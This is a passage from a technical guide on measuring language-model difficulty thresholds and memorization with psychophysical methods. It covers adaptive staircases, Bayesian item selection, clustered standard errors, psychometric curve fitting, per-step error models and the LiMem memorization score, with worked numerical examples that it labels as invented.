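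Testers can target a higher accuracy by requiring several correct answers in a row before each harder item. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS-WEB* (Grassi, Felline and colleagues, 2024), a free tool for hearing tests, uses rules of this kind that Levitt proposed in 1971. Psychologists call the most common one "one-up, two-down", where "down" means a weaker and therefore harder stimulus. A language model would get a larger puzzle after two correct answers in a row and a smaller one after any error. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the next move is towards harder items with probability p² and towards easier ones with probability 1 − p². These probabilities are equal when p² = 0.5, so the staircase settles near 70.7% correct. If the rule requires three correct answers in a row, the condition becomes p³ = 0.5 and the staircase settles near 79.4%.

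Unequal steps have a similar effect. The moves balance when

(step towards easier) / (step towards harder) = p / (1 − p)

Lilljebjörn and colleagues made the staircase's steps toward easier levels twice as large as its steps toward harder ones, to target 67% correct answers. They estimated the threshold by fitting a psychometric function to the answers, so the staircase served only to choose the levels. The traditional method averages the levels at which the staircase changed direction, which uses only some of the data.

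Bayesian methods use all the answers so far. The tester lists many candidate curves and gives each a starting probability, which software updates after every answer. The software then chooses the level x with the largest expected gain in information:

gain(x) = H(now) − expected H(after an answer at x)

H is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about which curve is right. Suppose the curve is steep and its threshold is equally likely to be four or eight people. A puzzle with two or twelve people would provide almost no information, because both candidate curves predict the same result, but a puzzle with six would nearly determine which curve is right.

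The original QUEST method assumes the slope is known and estimates only the threshold. Psi estimates both, according to *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*. QUEST+ allows more parameters and more than two possible responses. Paire and colleagues stopped QUEST+ after 64 trials, whereas testing at fixed levels took them about 180.

Saving trials matters a great deal with human subjects, who get tired and bored, but a language model doesn't tire, and a tester can send it hundreds of prompts at once. Fixed levels suit this kind of testing best because every prompt is ready at the start. A single staircase of 100 trials takes 100 rounds, since each level depends on the previous answer. Staircases make sense mainly when a rough threshold is enough and each answer is expensive. Running several side by side can save time. QUEST+ and Psi fall in between,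 because the software can choose a batch of levels, wait for all the answers and then update.

Cost can still justify choosing levels carefully. Kutomanov estimates that a full measurement of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which can write much longer answers than GPT-4o mini, would cost up to $9,500. A tester could first spread a small batch of trials over the whole range, then put most of the rest where accuracy falls. Kutomanov also chose his levels in response to earlier results, but he has not published the method, so others can recompute his figures but can't repeat how he chose the levels.

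A tester looking for memorization should be wary of concentrating trials near the threshold, because recall can show up as a raised floor at levels too hard for the model to solve, and methods that target the threshold run few trials at those levels. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that QUEST+ estimated guess and lapse rates less well than a version of Psi that can target those two rates. The paper's own method, a trained neural network, placed its trials near the threshold when set to estimate threshold and slope, but at the extremes when set to estimate guess and lapse rates.

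Staircases are designed for accuracy that only falls as items get harder, so they can also miss a later rise. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 could decode shift ciphers at shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but hardly any others. A simple staircase that started at 1 would alternate between 1 and 2, giving a threshold between them and almost never reaching 3, let alone 13. Bayesian methods have the same weakness if every candidate curve falls steadily. To catch such isolated peaks, the first batch should cover every level, or at least include the hard levels that are likely to be familiar to the model.

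Bayesian methods can also start from results on earlier observers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, found that this speeds up the early trials when the earlier results are a good guide. Starting from misleading results can be worse than starting without them, so the researchers added a filter that drops information conflicting with the new answers. An older model's threshold could easily be misleading if its successor is much better.

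### What counts as a trial

More trials make an estimate more precise, but the usual formula for the standard error assumes the trials are independent. If a model answers 100 independent items and gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Suppose the tester instead generates ten items and asks the model each one ten times. The model will find some items easier than others, so its answers to the same item will tend to agree. If each item gets k answers and any two of them have correlation ρ, then n answers are worth

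n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent trials. The table applies this to several ways of collecting 100 answers at 50% accuracy.

| Items | Answers per item | Correlation | Worth in independent trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | – | 100 | 5 points |
| 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 67 | 6 points |
| 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 33 | 9 points |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 18 | 12 points |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 16 points |

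Repeating the same ten items adds little information. If repeated answers to an item have a correlation of 0.5, ten items never give more information than 20 independent trials, however many answers the tester collects.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why by splitting the variance of an average score into two parts. If V is the variance in difficulty between items, W is the average variance of the answers to one item, and each of n items gets K answers, then

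variance of the average = (V + W/K) / n

Extra answers to the same item reduce only the W term. For a fixed total of N = nK answers, the variance is (KV + W) / N, which is smallest when K = 1. With a generator, it is therefore better to prompt with a new item than to repeat an old one. Repeated answers are more useful on a fixed benchmark, where no more items exist. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

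Different items can be correlated too. Puzzles from one template, or questions about one passage, tend to succeed or fail together. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for these correlations:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all pairs of different items in the same cluster, in both orders. If scores in a cluster agree more than chance would predict, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, also applies clustering to repeated answers. It cites the threefold figure as evidence about repeated answers, but Miller measured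 it on questions that share a passage.

In the word-replacement study, the number of requests, 2,958, is a much better guide to precision than the number of trials, 642,430, because trials in the same request tended to succeed or fail together. Each request contained 217 trials on average. In 995 requests GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text, and every later replacement in those answers counted as wrong. Kutomanov allowed for this dependence by giving each request its own random difficulty, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 units of log odds. If the model gets half of the replacements right in a typical request, it gets only about 8% right in a request that is one standard deviation harder, and about 92% in one that is one standard deviation easier.

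Each request should also start a new conversation. If a model can see its earlier answers, one mistake may lead to the next.

A tester can use earlier data to decide how many trials to run. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* drew random samples of different sizes from an earlier dataset, estimated the main parameters from each, and recorded how much the estimates varied. Going from the chosen sample size to the largest would have reduced the standard errors by a median of 0.5% of the parameter's value. The largest reduction was 15.9%, and the larger reductions were mostly for models whose choices did not fit the assumed curve well. If trials come in clusters, the tester should resample whole clusters, or the result will look too precise.

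### Temperature and prompt wording

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model picks the most probable token, so repeated answers to an item are nearly identical. Kutomanov set it to zero to reduce random variation and relied on new seeds for variety.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise, because doing so can increase the variance between questions. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if the chance was below. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances instead run from 1/3 to 1, setting the temperature to zero raises average accuracy from 67% to 75% without any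 change to the model itself.

Setting the temperature to zero can change a psychometric function even more. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering each true-or-false item correctly at one level, 70% at the next and 55% at the one after. At temperature zero it would score 100% at all three levels, so the decline would disappear. Testers should therefore use the temperature that people will use with the model, and report it. When the answer is a single token and the provider reveals the token probabilities, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct answer as the score, which removes the randomness of sampling. This doesn't work for a model that writes out its reasoning first.

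The wording of the prompt should stay the same at every difficulty level, or its effect can't be separated from that of difficulty. Kutomanov uses one fixed template and treats any change to it as a new version of the test. A threshold measured with one wording may still not hold for another. Kutomanov cites Dong and colleagues (2026), who gave models several versions of each task, some reworded and some with other small changes, and gave credit only if a model solved them all. Scores dropped by as much as 61.8%, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model. Part of the drop comes from the strict scoring, because a model that makes occasional random errors is more likely to fail at least one of several versions than to fail a single one.

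A tester can measure the effect of wording by giving the same items in several wordings at every level and comparing the thresholds between wordings. A hundred items in three wordings still count as only a hundred items, so all the answers to one item belong in one cluster.

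## Fitting the curve and stating how certain the threshold is

The tester uses the number of correct answers at each level to estimate a threshold and its margin of error. Software calculates the threshold, but it will return one for almost any data, so the tester must decide how to treat guesses and slips, and then check that the curve matches the results.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model solves arithmetic problems that take 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 steps and writes down the final number. The tester uses 50 new items at each level, and the model gets 49, 48, 41, 26, 10 and 3 right. The number is practically impossible to guess, so the guess rate is 0. The tester assumes a lapse rate of 0.02, which gives the curve

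ψ(x) = 0.98 / (1 + exp(β(x − α)))

A straight line drawn with a ruler is enough for a first estimate of the threshold. Dividing each share of correct answers by 0.98 removes the lapses and leaves F, the logistic part of the curve. Its log-odds, ln(F / (1 − F)), equal −β(x − α), so they fall on a straight line that crosses zero at α. Since 0.98 × 50 = 49, a level with k correct answers has log-odds of ln(k / (49 − k)). At eight steps, where k = 26, that is ln(26/23) = 0.12.

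| Steps | Correct out of 50 | Log-odds | Correct answers predicted by the final fit | Information about the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | infinite | 48.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 48 | 3.87 | 47.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 41 | 1.63 | 41.5 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 26 | 0.12 | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | −1.36 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 3 | −2.73 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The first value is infinite and the second is based on only two errors, so the tester fits the line to the last four. It falls by 0.73 per step and crosses zero at 8.2 steps. Some software reports the spread, 1/β, instead of the slope, which here is about 1.4 steps. Including the second value, at four steps, would move the crossing to 8.4, because ordinary line-fitting gives every point equal weight.

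Maximum likelihood uses all 300 answers and weights them properly. It finds the α and β that make the observed answers most probable, by maximizing the log-likelihood

ℓ(α, β) = Σ [k ln ψ(x) + (50 − k) ln(1 − ψ(x))]

where the sum runs over the six levels. The software can start from the line's values and adjust both parameters until no small change increases ℓ. It ends at α = 8.23 and β = 0.77, a spread of 1.3 steps. The log-likelihood there is only about 0.1 higher than at the line's values, so the data barely distinguish the two fits. Lapses lower the whole curve slightly, so accuracy itself crosses 50% at 8.18 steps. The threshold is 8.2 steps on either definition.

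The last column of the table shows how much each level contributes to the precision of the threshold. The formula is w = 50ψ(1 − F)² / (1 − ψ), and the standard error is approximately

SE(α) ≈ 1 / (β√Σw) = 1 / (0.77 × √29.2) = 0.24

The 95% interval for the threshold is therefore about 7.7 to 8.7 steps. The eight-step items supply two fifths of the information, and the two-step items supply almost none.

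To compare familiar items with new ones, the tester needs two such curves. If each threshold has a standard error of 0.24, the standard error of their difference is √(0.24² + 0.24²) = 0.34, so a threshold shift of less than about 0.7 steps could easily be due to chance. Halving that margin would take four times as many items.

### Slips on easy items

If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success on an item and the model gets it wrong, the log-likelihood falls by −ln 0.001, or 6.9. With a lapse rate of 5%, the curve predicts only 94.9% for the same item, and the error lowers the log-likelihood by about 3.0. An error on an item with even odds lowers it by only 0.7. If the tester sets the lapse rate to zero, the fit can reduce the penalty for errors on easy items only by predicting lower accuracy on those items, which makes the whole curve shallower.

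Wichmann and Hill (2001) illustrate this with an imaginary observer who has done 299 trials without a lapse. On the last trial, at the easiest level, the observer blinks, guesses and is wrong. With the lapse rate fixed at zero, that single answer cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the lapse rate is estimated too, the slope is 1.062, almost what it was before.

The arithmetic example is less fragile because its curve is less steep. Fixing the lapse rate at zero changes the threshold from 8.2 to 8.1 and the slope from 0.77 to 0.72. But if the model also missed four more of the two-step items, the slope would drop to 0.60 and the threshold to 8.0, even with its answers to harder items unchanged.

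When Wichmann and Hill fitted curves to 672,000 simulated experiments, assuming no lapses led them to underestimate the slope by up to 30%. As the number of trials grew, the bias stayed the same size but the interval around the estimate shrank, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% interval.

They recommend letting the software fit a lapse rate between 0 and 0.06. This works only if the test includes very easy items. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a package for fitting psychometric functions, warns that data without such items contain virtually no information about the lapse rate.

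The upper limit of 0.06 on the lapse rate reflects experience with human observers, and language models can exceed it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to do chains of 48 and 96 calculations. For the longer chains, 69 of 800 runs gave no answer the scoring program could read, compared with at most 17 of 800 in any other condition. These failures became more common as the level rose, so a single lapse rate can't describe them. A tester should count unreadable answers separately and report the threshold with and without them.

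The guess rate needs the same care on familiar items, because recall raises the floor of the curve. Suppose the model in the arithmetic example recalls a fifth of the familiar items at every level and otherwise has the same skill. It would get about 49, 48, 43, 31, 18 and 12 right, and its accuracy would cross 50% at roughly 8.9 steps. A fit with the guess rate fixed at 0 puts the threshold at 9.3, which exaggerates the shift from 8.2, yet that fit still passes the usual goodness-of-fit test. To estimate the floor, the tester needs levels well beyond 12 steps, where skill contributes almost nothing.

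### Bootstrap intervals and the test of fit

The standard error above assumes that the curve has the right shape and that the answers are independent. A bootstrap relaxes the second assumption. The tester draws 50 items at random from the 50 at each level, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The software refits the curve to this sample and records the threshold. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the thresholds form the confidence interval. The tester keeps repeated answers to the same item together when resampling, as with any other cluster.

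A bootstrap interval can be narrow around a badly fitting curve, so the tester needs a separate check. The usual measure is the deviance,

D = 2 Σ [k ln(k / np) + (n − k) ln((n − k) / (n − np))]

where n is the number of items at a level and np is the number of correct answers that the curve predicts. A perfect match gives D = 0. In the arithmetic example, D is about 0.6. In theory, it should follow roughly a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom (six levels minus two fitted parameters), and values above 9.5 would occur only 5% of the time.

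A value of 0.6 is suspiciously low. Only about 3% of real data sets would match their curve so closely, and these figures do so because they are made up. Wichmann and Hill complain that published data sets are "too good to be true" more often than one would hope, perhaps because experimenters drop outliers without reporting it.

They also warn against relying on the chi-squared distribution when there are few trials per level. In one of their simulations, with two trials at each of 240 levels, using it would have meant wrongly rejecting about 90% of the data sets. They suggest instead simulating at least 10,000 experiments from the fitted curve, calculating the deviance of each, and seeing where the deviance of the real data falls among them.

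A curve can have an acceptable total deviance and still miss the data in a systematic way. In a vision experiment with ten levels, Wichmann and Hill found an unremarkable deviance of 8.34. But the differences between the data and the curve had a correlation of −0.61 with the predicted accuracy, and fewer than 1% of simulated experiments had a correlation that low. They concluded that the curve had the wrong shape. To detect learning, they also check whether the differences are correlated with the order of the trials. If a language model runs on a company's servers, checking the trial order might also reveal that the company changed the model during the test.

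When the data scatter more widely than independent answers should, testers can use psignifit, a free toolbox for MATLAB and Python. Version 4 uses the method from *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016). It fits a beta-binomial model (University of Tübingen, *Psignifit*), in which the true success rate can vary around the curve, and the intervals widen accordingly.

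Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used psignifit to compare people with image classifiers. They generated 300 images that ranged from duck to rabbit in five steps, asked people which animal they saw, and fitted a logistic curve to the share who answered "rabbit". They showed the same images to eight classifiers. A classifier gives probabilities rather than a choice, so the researchers drew one random answer per image from those probabilities and treated the set of answers as one simulated participant. They simulated as many participants as there were people and fitted the same curve. The classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did, and most switched more abruptly.

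This puts people and machines on the same scale, but the simulated participants are not independent, because they share one classifier and one set of images and differ only in the random draws. Adding more of them would shrink the apparent error without testing any new images. Repeated answers from a language model have the same limitation.

### Thresholds beyond the tested levels, and accuracy that rises again

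If the model still gets 80% right at the hardest level, the software will extend the curve until it reaches 50%. The resulting threshold depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the data, so the tester should report only that the threshold lies above the hardest level. Even a model that solves 50 out of 50 items could, at 95% confidence, have a true accuracy as low as 94%.

METR, a research organization, plots AI agents' success on tasks against the time a person needs for them. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) discusses two curves that fit METR's results about equally well, but their estimates of the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. The data include few tasks short enough to show which curve is right.

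Accuracy can also rise from one level to the next, and the tester should first check whether the rise is due to chance. If a model gets 20 out of 50 items right at one level and 26 out of 50 at the next, the difference is 12 percentage points with a standard error of 10. The tester should run new items at both levels before interpreting the rise. If it disappears, a falling curve is still reasonable.

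If it persists, the tester should report accuracy at each level and look for the cause. A fitting program would have returned a threshold for GPT-4's results on shift ciphers, but that number would not have shown the peaks that revealed the model's reliance on familiar shifts.

### A small error rate at every step

The logistic curve is a convenient shape, with no theory of why a model fails. For tasks with many steps, a simple theory leads to a different curve. Suppose that, like the error-prone reasoner in the cipher example, a model makes an error at each step with probability ε, that errors are independent, and that one error spoils the answer. It gets past each step with probability 1 − ε, and so past all n with probability

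P(n) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the threshold:

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε)

An error rate of 1% gives a threshold of 69 steps, 0.5% gives 138, and 0.1% gives 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and point out that small gains in single-step accuracy produce large gains in the length of task a model can finish. A test of ten-step problems would largely miss these gains, because reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises accuracy on such problems only from 90% to 99%.

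A constant error rate per step can also make accuracy appear to collapse. With ε at 1%, a model solves 90% of ten-step problems, 37% of hundred-step problems and practically no thousand-step ones, even though it applies the same method with the same reliability throughout. Sinha and colleagues make this argument about failures on long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where models follow the right plan for many steps before going wrong. A steep fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model memorized the short problems and has no general method.

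The deviance can show whether the theory fits. In the arithmetic example, the best-fitting constant error rate is 8.4% per step. This rate puts the threshold at 7.9 steps, close to the logistic estimate, but it predicts 42 correct answers at two steps, where the imaginary model gave 49, and 17 at twelve steps, where the model gave 3. The deviance is about 80, against 0.6 for the logistic curve, so a constant error rate per step does not explain the model's failures.

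### Whether the error rate stays constant

Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a task that required almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt listed five-letter words and gave a number for each. At every turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models answered without showing any working, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

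The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though only slightly for the largest models. With more errors in the history, accuracy dropped further, and larger models were no less affected. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones.

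Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption, but it can't lower a threshold for error-free runs, because the history contains no errors to influence the model until the first one occurs. The formula is too optimistic for such runs because of the decline that occurred even with a clean history. Self-conditioning matters when a test gives credit for each step, or when a model can still recover from an error.

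Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, by contrast, were as accurate at turn 100 after a history full of errors as after a correct one. The researchers also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, the limit was 2,176 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 432 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate were constant, these limits would correspond to one error in about 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps, respectively.

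Steps are harder to count outside such artificial tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead measured a task's length by the time a person would need to complete it, and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. The 50% threshold is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this model, the 80% threshold should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% threshold of 15 minutes and a 50% threshold of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

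He changed his mind in 2026, after a new analysis fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

P(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the scale and k the shape. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people was 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

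Ord's 2025 paper had mentioned another explanation in a footnote. Suppose half of the tasks have an error rate of 10% per step and the other half 1%, and neither rate changes. Overall, 5.5% of runs fail at the first step. By step 50, almost every surviving run is on an easier task, and the failure rate is down to about 1%. The average falls because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed, not because the agent improves. Zhao proves that success curves of the kind METR uses can't distinguish the two explanations. They can't even rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

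Repeated runs of the same tasks help separate differences between tasks from changes in the failure rate within a task. Suppose agents succeed half the time on tasks of a certain length. Two independent runs of a task both succeed 25% of the time if every task is equally hard, but 50% of the time if half of the tasks are always solved and half never are. Zhao used this kind of information and found no evidence in METR's data that failure rates fall within a task. For some of the strongest models, the results pointed to rising rates.

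However, that reading assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task, and Zhao's own experiments contradict this. He gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, 100 chains of 24 simple calculations and the same chains extended to 48, and ran each version eight times. The model got the first 24 calculations all right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued. Constant error rates of 0.6% and 1.4% per step would give these results. On gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 calculations dropped by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 to 96.

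Zhao traced most of the effect in Qwen3-8B, and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b, to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The error rate also rose within a run. If it had been no higher in the second half of each 48-step chain than in the first, Qwen3-8B would have finished at least 49 percentage points more of the chains correctly. The evidence comes from two fairly small models and one artificial task, but it shows that ε can depend on both the length of the task and the position of the step.

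The constant-error curve is still a useful baseline, because departures from it suggest what to check next. If accuracy falls faster than the curve, the tester can record the first wrong step in each run and compare the same opening steps in short and long tasks. If it falls more slowly, the items may differ in difficulty, or the model may be recalling some of the answers. A model that recalls a tenth of the items will never score below 10%, however many steps they have, and on a graph this looks like an error rate that declines with length. Repeated runs can't separate these two causes, because the model gets both memorized and easy items right every time, so the tester needs new items of the same length.

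## Measuring recall when the training items are known

Most testers don't know what a commercial model was trained on, so they have to guess which test items were in the training data. Researchers who train a model themselves can generate a pool of items, pick half at random, train the model on that half and test it on both halves. Random choice makes the halves alike in difficulty, wording and length, so a clear difference in accuracy must come from the training. Plotting accuracy against level for each half gives one psychometric function for the trained items and one for the new items.

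In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) applied this design to language models with one billion and eight billion parameters. They inserted questions from well-known benchmarks into the training text, randomly assigning each question to appear up to 256 times or not at all. They also trained matching models without the insertions. How well a model memorized a text depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the training corpus. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized a text less well than models trained on 100 billion.

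### From two accuracies to a recall estimate

Let f be the model's accuracy on familiar items at some level, and p its accuracy on new items at the same level. If it recalls a familiar item with probability r, then f = r + (1 − r)p, as before, and rearranging gives

r = (f − p) / (1 − p)

If the model gets 90% of familiar items and 60% of new ones right, it has gained 30 of a possible 40 points, so r is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. At a harder level, with 55% and 10%, it has gained 45 of a possible 90 points, so r is only 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, although the raw gap is wider. The value of p has to be measured on the model after training, because the training may also have improved its skill.

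The estimate is unreliable on easy items. With n items of each kind, its standard error is approximately

SE(r) ≈ (1 − r) √[(f/(1 − f) + p/(1 − p)) / n]

With 100 items of each kind, the standard error is 0.08 for the first example and 0.06 for the second. But if the model gets 97% of familiar items and 95% of new ones right, r is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.43, so the estimate is almost uninformative. If the model also slips on 2% of the items it remembers, the denominator should be 0.98 − p instead of 1 − p, where p is the proportion of new items it gets right, and the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.67. Levels at which the model fails many new items are therefore the most useful.

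The formula assumes that recall and skill are independent, so that the model is equally likely to remember items it could have solved and items it couldn't. Without this assumption, the first example gives only a range for recall at each level. At the easier level, the model remembers 30% of all the items if it remembers only those it can't solve, and 90% if it also remembers every item it can solve. At the harder level, the limits are 45% and 55%, so a tester can't say at which level the model remembers more. The tester can still say that the model answered from memory 75% of the items it would otherwise have failed at the easier level, and 50% at the harder one.

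### Training on Knights and Knaves puzzles

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained models on puzzles in which each of two to eight people is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, and Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is one. The only consistent answer is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave.

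The generator draws a random statement for each person and keeps only puzzles with exactly one solution. About 30% of random eight-person puzzles pass. There are roughly 10²⁴ different puzzles of that size, so a new one is very unlikely to match a training puzzle. There are far fewer two-person puzzles, and the researchers used only 200 for training, compared with 1,000 at every other level. They set aside 100 puzzles per level for testing.

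The program also generates six altered versions of each puzzle. Two change the logic: one replaces a person's whole statement, and the other replaces a single claim within a statement. A solver checks that the altered puzzle has a single solution that differs from the original one. For example, Oliver might instead say that he and Jacob are both knights, which changes the solution to both being knights. The other four versions change the wording. One uses rare names, one reorders the statements, one replaces "knight" and "knave" with pairs such as "saint" and "sinner", and one swaps the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

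The researchers combine the results into a score called LiMem, short for "local inconsistency-based memorization":

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after an alteration. LiMem is the share of all puzzles that the model solves only in their original form. If a model solves 90 out of 100 puzzles and still solves 50 of those 90 after the alteration, its consistency is 50/90 and its LiMem is 0.9 × (1 − 50/90) = 0.40.

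Xie and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on each size of puzzle. They trained some copies on only the answers and others on worked reasoning as well. GPT-4o mini reached nearly 100% on its training puzzles. LiMem reached about 50% on eight-person training puzzles and was higher for five and eight people than for three. Changes to the logic produced higher LiMem scores than most changes of wording, so the models could often solve a familiar puzzle when it was reworded.

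The exception was swapping the roles, where the models got almost none of the puzzles right and LiMem for Llama 3 8B rose to about 80%. The likely cause is a general tendency to treat knights as honest, which has little to do with remembering particular puzzles. Xie and colleagues suspected this and put little weight on the role-swapped puzzles.

The same training made the models better at new puzzles. Copies trained on puzzles of one size generally improved on smaller and larger ones too. The researchers also trained GPT-4o mini on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, without any reasoning. It went from solving almost no new eight-person puzzles to solving 52% of them. Llama 3 8B, trained in the same way, solved 87% of new three-person puzzles, which it could not have done by recalling answers to eight-person puzzles.

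Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer was wrong. Each wrong answer flipped the role of at least one person in the puzzle but often left the others correct, so the answers still carried some information. GPT-4o mini improved when up to half of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to activations from the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, and it separated true from false statements about a puzzle almost perfectly. However, they scored the classifier on the same statements they had fitted it to, which makes a high score easy to reach. The increase in the score after fine-tuning is better evidence that the model had learned something about the logic.

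### A model that recalls nothing can still have a high LiMem

Suppose a model has no memory of any puzzle and solves each version independently with probability p. Its LiMem, the chance that it solves the original and fails the altered version, is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. Xie and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but that doesn't remove the problem, because an altered puzzle is a new prompt on which the model can make a new mistake.

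The baseline is lower if some puzzles are much harder than others, because the model then tends to solve both versions or neither. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Llama 2 twice on 1,319 school mathematics questions it had not seen, marking one answer per question each time. The two marks differed on 19% of the questions. In about half of those cases the model would have been right the first time and wrong the second, so a score like LiMem would be about 0.095 even if the altered question were identical to the original. The model solved about 22% of the questions on average, so if they had all been equally hard, the baseline p(1 − p) would have been 0.17.

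A tester needs the score on unseen puzzles as a baseline. Xie and colleagues plot LiMem, their memorization score, for both training and test puzzles, and note that it can be lower for the test puzzles. But they don't subtract the test score from the training score, so the 50% for eight-person puzzles includes ordinary mistakes.

Their consistency figures are more informative. On puzzles with five and eight people, the models were less consistent on training puzzles than on test puzzles. Random slips don't explain this difference, because they would have affected both sets alike, but recall explains it well. The test puzzles a model solves are mostly easy, and so are their altered versions. On the training set, the model also recalls answers to some hard puzzles and then fails the altered versions. On puzzles with three people, consistency was about the same on both sets, so the comparison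 gives no sign of recall.

LiMem also depends on difficulty in a way that can mislead. Suppose the model recalls a training puzzle with probability r but has to solve the altered version like a new puzzle. Then

LiMem (familiar) = [r + (1 − r)p] × (1 − p)

LiMem (new) = p(1 − p)

and the difference between them is r(1 − p)². The table uses invented figures for a model that recalls half of the training puzzles at every level.

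| Accuracy on new puzzles | Accuracy on familiar puzzles | LiMem, familiar | LiMem, new | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 85% | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

LiMem on familiar puzzles rises fivefold as they get harder, although recall, r, is 0.5 in every row. Xie and colleagues suggest that models, much like people, memorize more when they don't understand a task. They may be right, but a higher LiMem at harder levels is not enough to show it. To compare recall between levels, a tester can divide the difference by (1 − p)², which recovers r.

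*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) offers some support for their suggestion from a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It reports that models memorized more of the false answers they had produced during this training when the question was harder.

LiMem can also rise while a model becomes more consistent. If a model solves 30% of its training puzzles and fails 80% of those when they are altered, LiMem is 0.24. If it later solves all of them and fails half when they are altered, LiMem is 0.50. Xie and colleagues saw LiMem rise during fine-tuning as the share of inconsistent successes fell. For a model that solves every training puzzle, LiMem equals its failure rate on the altered ones, so a score of 0.5 means it still solves half of them.

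*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, used LiMem to compare two ways of training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about three to seven people raised the model's accuracy on new eight-person puzzles from 1% to 67%, while LiMem barely rose and sometimes fell. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers raised LiMem quickly but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. The team concluded that fine-tuning memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes.

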